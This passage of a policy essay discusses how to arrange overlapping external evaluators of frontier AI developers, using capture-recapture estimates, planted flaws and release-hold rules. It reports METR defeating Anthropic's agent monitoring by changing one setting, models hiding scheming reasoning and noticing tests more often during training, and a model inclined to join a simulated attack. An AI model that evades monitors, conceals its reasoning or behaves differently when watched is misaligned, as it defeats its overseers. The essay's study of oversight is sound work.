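The second row may matter most. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. Changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely to cover it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Ten evaluators testing the finished model from outside would probably all have missed it.

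When METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident, they had six days on site, could not query the model involved, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Another team with the same restrictions would have shared many of their blind spots.

Evaluators who are permanently present at a developer may grow friendly with the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having their colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. They also discuss unannounced visits, which are normal in food inspection and nuclear safeguards. These would make it harder for a developer to tidy up beforehand, as American banks seem to have done before federal examinations. But rotating evaluators means losing knowledge of the company's systems, and surprise visits are hard to arrange when each visitor needs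 vetting and a company laptop.

Charnock and colleagues treat additional evaluation organisations mainly as a way to add expertise and viewpoints. They do not identify which questions should have two examiners, although their common minimum would be a sensible place to start.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) would build each assessment around the developer's own safety claims, which the evaluator tries to confirm or refute and then reports on publicly. A companion post, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the measures that align and control it:

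- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests found no tendency towards it.
- Models never attempted it while the company was using them internally.
- The company would notice if a model reasoned about it.

Fixed claims make evaluators easier to compare, because two evaluators can give conflicting answers to the same question. But the four claims are not separate layers of safety, because the third provides very little assurance if the fourth is false. A company that can't detect subversive reasoning may not know about attempts at subversion.

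Evaluators who all work from the same list of claims may all overlook a danger that the list leaves out. One evaluator could test the claims while another searches the same model for dangers without using the list.

### Private overseers that compete

Ball proposes letting the market produce a variety of overseers. The government would authorise private bodies to certify frontier developers. Certification would be voluntary, but a certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. The government could authorise any number of bodies, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball expects a central regulator to adapt too slowly and would rather try several approaches than guess which is best.

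Letting developers choose among certifiers would give the industry a range of methods, but not necessarily any redundancy. If a developer uses only one certifier, the others will not catch what that one misses. Lenient certifiers could also attract more developers. Suppose five certifiers miss 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 30% of dangers. They miss 16% on average, but if every developer picks the most lenient, 30% get through.

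Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, with the government overseeing the private bodies. To do this well, the government would need to know which bodies are lax, and it can't learn this from their certificates. It could send all of them the same models with hidden flaws and compare which flaws each one finds. It could also assign each developer a second certifier at random. A body would find it harder to attract customers by being lenient if a rival might recheck its work.

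The legal protection also has a drawback. The threat of lawsuits gives a developer a reason to prevent misuse even if no overseer is watching, and Ball would give up part of that threat in exchange for certification. The exchange is worthwhile only if certifiers prevent more harm than the lost part of the threat would have.

### Arranging the overlap

A developer or regulator that wants useful overlap should begin with a list of questions, such as whether models have misbehaved in internal use, and give each one a named owner. The owner is accountable for whether somebody has examined the question properly. A second evaluator then examines some of the same questions using a different method. This partly answers Finer's objection, because adding an evaluator does not change who is responsible.

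There are too few experts to double every check, so a second evaluator should work where only one outside evaluator is checking and a missed problem would do the most damage. At OpenAI, the obvious candidate is misbehaviour in internal use, which only Apollo is assigned to check. If Apollo studied the cases that OpenAI's monitors had flagged, another evaluator could draw its own random sample from all transcripts, flagged or not.

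Two evaluators with similar staff and methods could still catch different errors if they test a model at different stages of its development. Charnock and colleagues cite evidence that scheming may increase during training and then become hidden because the model has learned to describe its reasoning innocently. They also report that during one phase of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to more than 20%. An evaluator who tests an early version may therefore see behavior that later versions conceal, while one who tests the final version sees the model the company will use.

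Two evaluators who share a question can start differently, one with the developer's documents and the other with its own tests. Charnock and colleagues recommend using the documents to decide what to test, which saves time. But an evaluator who does this may check less independently, like the hospital nurse who hears a colleague's answer before checking the dose.

Both overseers should then file written findings, perhaps with a committee of the board, before they confer. The committee should keep the original versions if either overseer later revises its conclusions. A common format would also help. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, on the website of Canada's industry department, proposes reporting principles meant to make evaluators' results comparable.

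The rule for stopping a release or an internal system should exist before anyone needs it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to stock exchanges, which suspend trading when prices move past a preset level. An AI company could let any evaluator impose a three-day hold. If a second evaluator agreed, the hold would continue until the board replied in writing, and only the board or a regulator could cancel the release. In the earlier example of five overseers who each wrongly flag 5% of safe models, holds would affect almost a quarter of safe models, but the average delay across all safe models would be less than a day.

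No outside evaluator at OpenAI or Anthropic has the power to stop a system today. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, or directly to the committee, so it can at least bypass the staff whose work it assesses. Rosenbacke and colleagues would want any power to stop a system tested under independent observation, because a power that nobody has used or tested is only a claim. They think the most informative measure is how many decisions changed after a challenge.

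### Measuring the overlap

Capture-recapture, the method used earlier to compare two evaluators' lists, gives a rough check on whether an arrangement works. In that example, the evaluators found 20 and 15 problems, with ten in common, so the estimated total was 30, five of them still unfound. The estimate is loose because the numbers are small, and a standard formula puts the total between the 25 problems already found and about 36.

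Shared blind spots distort the estimate more than small numbers do. Suppose there are another 20 problems that neither evaluator's methods can detect. The two lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 25 left to find.

Different specialities instead make the estimate too high. If the two evaluators mostly looked in different places and had only two problems in common, the formula would give a total of 150. The formula is therefore harder to apply to evaluators who deliberately use different methods, as they should. The comparison is fairest when both evaluators searched the whole of the same model for one type of danger. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same problem, which is not always obvious, as Nogueira and colleagues found when 16 patterns of failure turned out to come mostly from one cause.

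Anthropic's two searches for break-ins by its models provide a small test of the formula. One found three incidents and the other found four, including the same three, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would mean none were missed. But the estimate is weak because four incidents are very few, and the same company ran both searches and knew by the second what such an incident looked like. A company that hosts several evaluators could make a better estimate privately, because it can see all their unredacted findings.

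Planted flaws give firmer evidence, because whoever hides a flaw knows that it is there. Suppose two evaluators each examine the same 20 models, each with one hidden flaw, and each evaluator misses six. If their misses were independent, about two flaws would escape both evaluators. If five escape both, the second evaluator has caught only one flaw that the first missed. Including some models without flaws would let the organisers measure false alarms, which they can't do by comparing lists. They could also test whether teams try less hard when they think a second team is checking the same models, by telling some teams this and telling others that they are working alone.

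The results can also correct an estimate of the number of problems in a real model. In this example, the pair found 15 of the 20 planted flaws, or 75%. If they found 25 real problems in a model, the estimated total would be about 33. This assumes that real problems are as easy to find as planted ones, which is probably optimistic, since people can plant only flaws they have thought of. A model with a dangerous flaw also needs careful containment, as UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 suggests.

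Researchers have used planted faults to test overseers on a small scale. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the objective. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its training data, did not. METR similarly tested an internal overseer by attacking Anthropic's monitoring.

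Automated overseers can fail such tests too. Charnock and colleagues describe a model called Hacker-Opus that was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment in it. Each of these exercises involved one model or one monitoring system, so they can show that an overseer missed something, but not how often two overseers would miss the same thing.
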